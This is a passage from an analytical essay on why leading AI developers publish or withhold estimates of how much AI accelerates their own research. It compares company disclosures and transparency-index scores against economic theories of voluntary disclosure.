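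Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, credits OpenAI with setting the standard for transparency and Google with starting to follow it, and calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible. His figures imply that agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. In his view, Anthropic had not released data as detailed or as high in quality. But Anthropic had published estimates of labour uplift and allowed an outside estimate of progress acceleration, which are closer to what governments need to know than success rates on individual tasks.

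Meta told investors in January 2026 that output per engineer had risen by 30% since the start of 2025, mostly because of AI coding agents. The figure covers engineers across the company, many of whom work on its apps. Six months earlier its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had written that Meta was seeing glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, but he gave no figure. Meta also joined Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, but the pilot was about the risk of AI agents going rogue inside companies, not research speed.

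Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave his estimate of 20 to 30% at a conference in April 2025. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) covers the model's potential for abuse, harmful tendencies and dangerous abilities, but not its effect on xAI's research. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, publish papers on their methods and let anyone download many of their models. This gives rivals some of the technical information that American developers keep secret, but the two companies say much less about how AI changes their own work.

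### How open the companies are in general

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclosed about their main models, including training data, computing power, risks and use. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and xAI 14. Microsoft was not scored.

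OpenAI's score had fallen by 14 points in a year and Meta's by 29, partly because the index had changed. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest American developers score in the middle because they want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. If so, a company would stop disclosing once it had disclosed enough to avoid embarrassment. The unraveling argument would then fail, because it assumes that better news always brings a better response.

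The index does not measure disclosure of research speedups and is a poor guide to it. OpenAI scored below Google in 2025 but published much more about its research speed the following year. Scores also depend on effort, since companies that prepared their own transparency reports did considerably better. xAI's very low score does suggest that its reticence about research is a general habit rather than a specific decision about speedups.

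### The predictions and the record

| Explanation | Who should speak, and when | What they should publish, and to whom | How the record compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unraveling | Every developer with a figure, immediately | Checkable figures, to everyone | Several developers have said little |
| Cost of informing rivals | Developers with enough to gain from investors; details only when old | Headlines to the public, details in confidence | Mostly fits, except for compute |
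| Doubt about who has measured | Developers with good results, especially if they have published before | Favourable figures, to everyone | OpenAI and Anthropic kept publishing, but OpenAI included poor results |
| Cheap talk | Any developer, at any time | Vague or flattering claims, mainly to investors | Fits the figures on AI-written code |
| Political costs | Slow developers, and fast ones that want regulation | Low or high figures, to governments and voters | Fits Google and Anthropic in opposite ways |
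| Research races | Developers far ahead of their rivals | Progress that would discourage rivals | OpenAI and Anthropic published despite being close |
| Need for capital | Developers about to raise money | Headlines, to investors | Fits Anthropic |

The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic is the hardest to reconcile with the models of research races. In Kocourek's model, a firm that reveals a breakthrough gets nothing in return, so close rivals wait for each other. But Anthropic released internal data in June, OpenAI followed in September, and Anthropic responded to OpenAI's loss trend within a month. The two companies deal with each other repeatedly, so each may publish partly in the hope that the other will reciprocate. OpenAI said it wanted to encourage a norm of disclosure and thought the law should require companies to track their progress publicly.

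Both companies may also want the information needed for a joint slowdown, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki also asked for mandatory safety rules when calling for a slowdown in September. But the companies' disclosures could persuade investors that both are close to automating research.

The risk of helping rivals explains what Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment better than what the company published itself. Chan and colleagues rated compute distribution as one of the most sensitive measures, yet Anthropic published a breakdown of its compute in September. A broad breakdown may be of little use to a rival, or Anthropic may have accepted the risk to support its case for pacing AI. METR's planned compute check, which Anthropic dropped, would have made the breakdown more credible.

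OpenAI's disclosure that its system failed three quarters of the hardest tasks is hard to reconcile with any theory in which companies publish only good news. The salesman in Milgrom's model would not volunteer such a result. OpenAI may have published it because admitting failures makes its successes easier to believe, or because poor results reassure a regulator worried about runaway research. It may also have meant what it said about informing the public, a motive that most of the theoretical models leave out.

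Google's finding of no significant acceleration is equally ambiguous. A company worried about regulation would want to report it, but so would an honest company whose research hadn't accelerated. Alphabet also earns most of its money from other businesses, so it has less need than Anthropic to impress investors with its research speed. It can give investors the share of code and readers of its safety reports a more cautious conclusion. But anyone can read both, and Farrell and Gibbons's model suggests that readers should consider the other audience when judging either.

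Silence is even harder to interpret. xAI might have a small speedup, have no estimate of it, fear helping rivals, or have investors who care more about its parent company's rocket business. Any of these would lead it to publish nothing. Outsiders could rule some of them out if they knew xAI's true speedup and whether it had measured it, but xAI has disclosed neither.

At least four theories would have predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would publish the most, because both depend mainly on AI for their revenue, need enormous amounts of outside capital, are known to measure their speedups and have called for regulation. Predicting that pair correctly therefore does little to support one of these theories over the others, even though a random guess would have only a 1 in 21 chance of picking the right two developers from a group of seven. A larger group would help, because a researcher could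 compare developers that differed in only one respect.

The companies' decisions are not independent, since Anthropic's December release replied directly to OpenAI. Most of the detailed disclosures date from 2026, when research appears to have accelerated, Anthropic sold shares to the public and the industry argued over whether to slow down. Any of these could have led developers to publish more, and there is no comparable group of developers unaffected by them.
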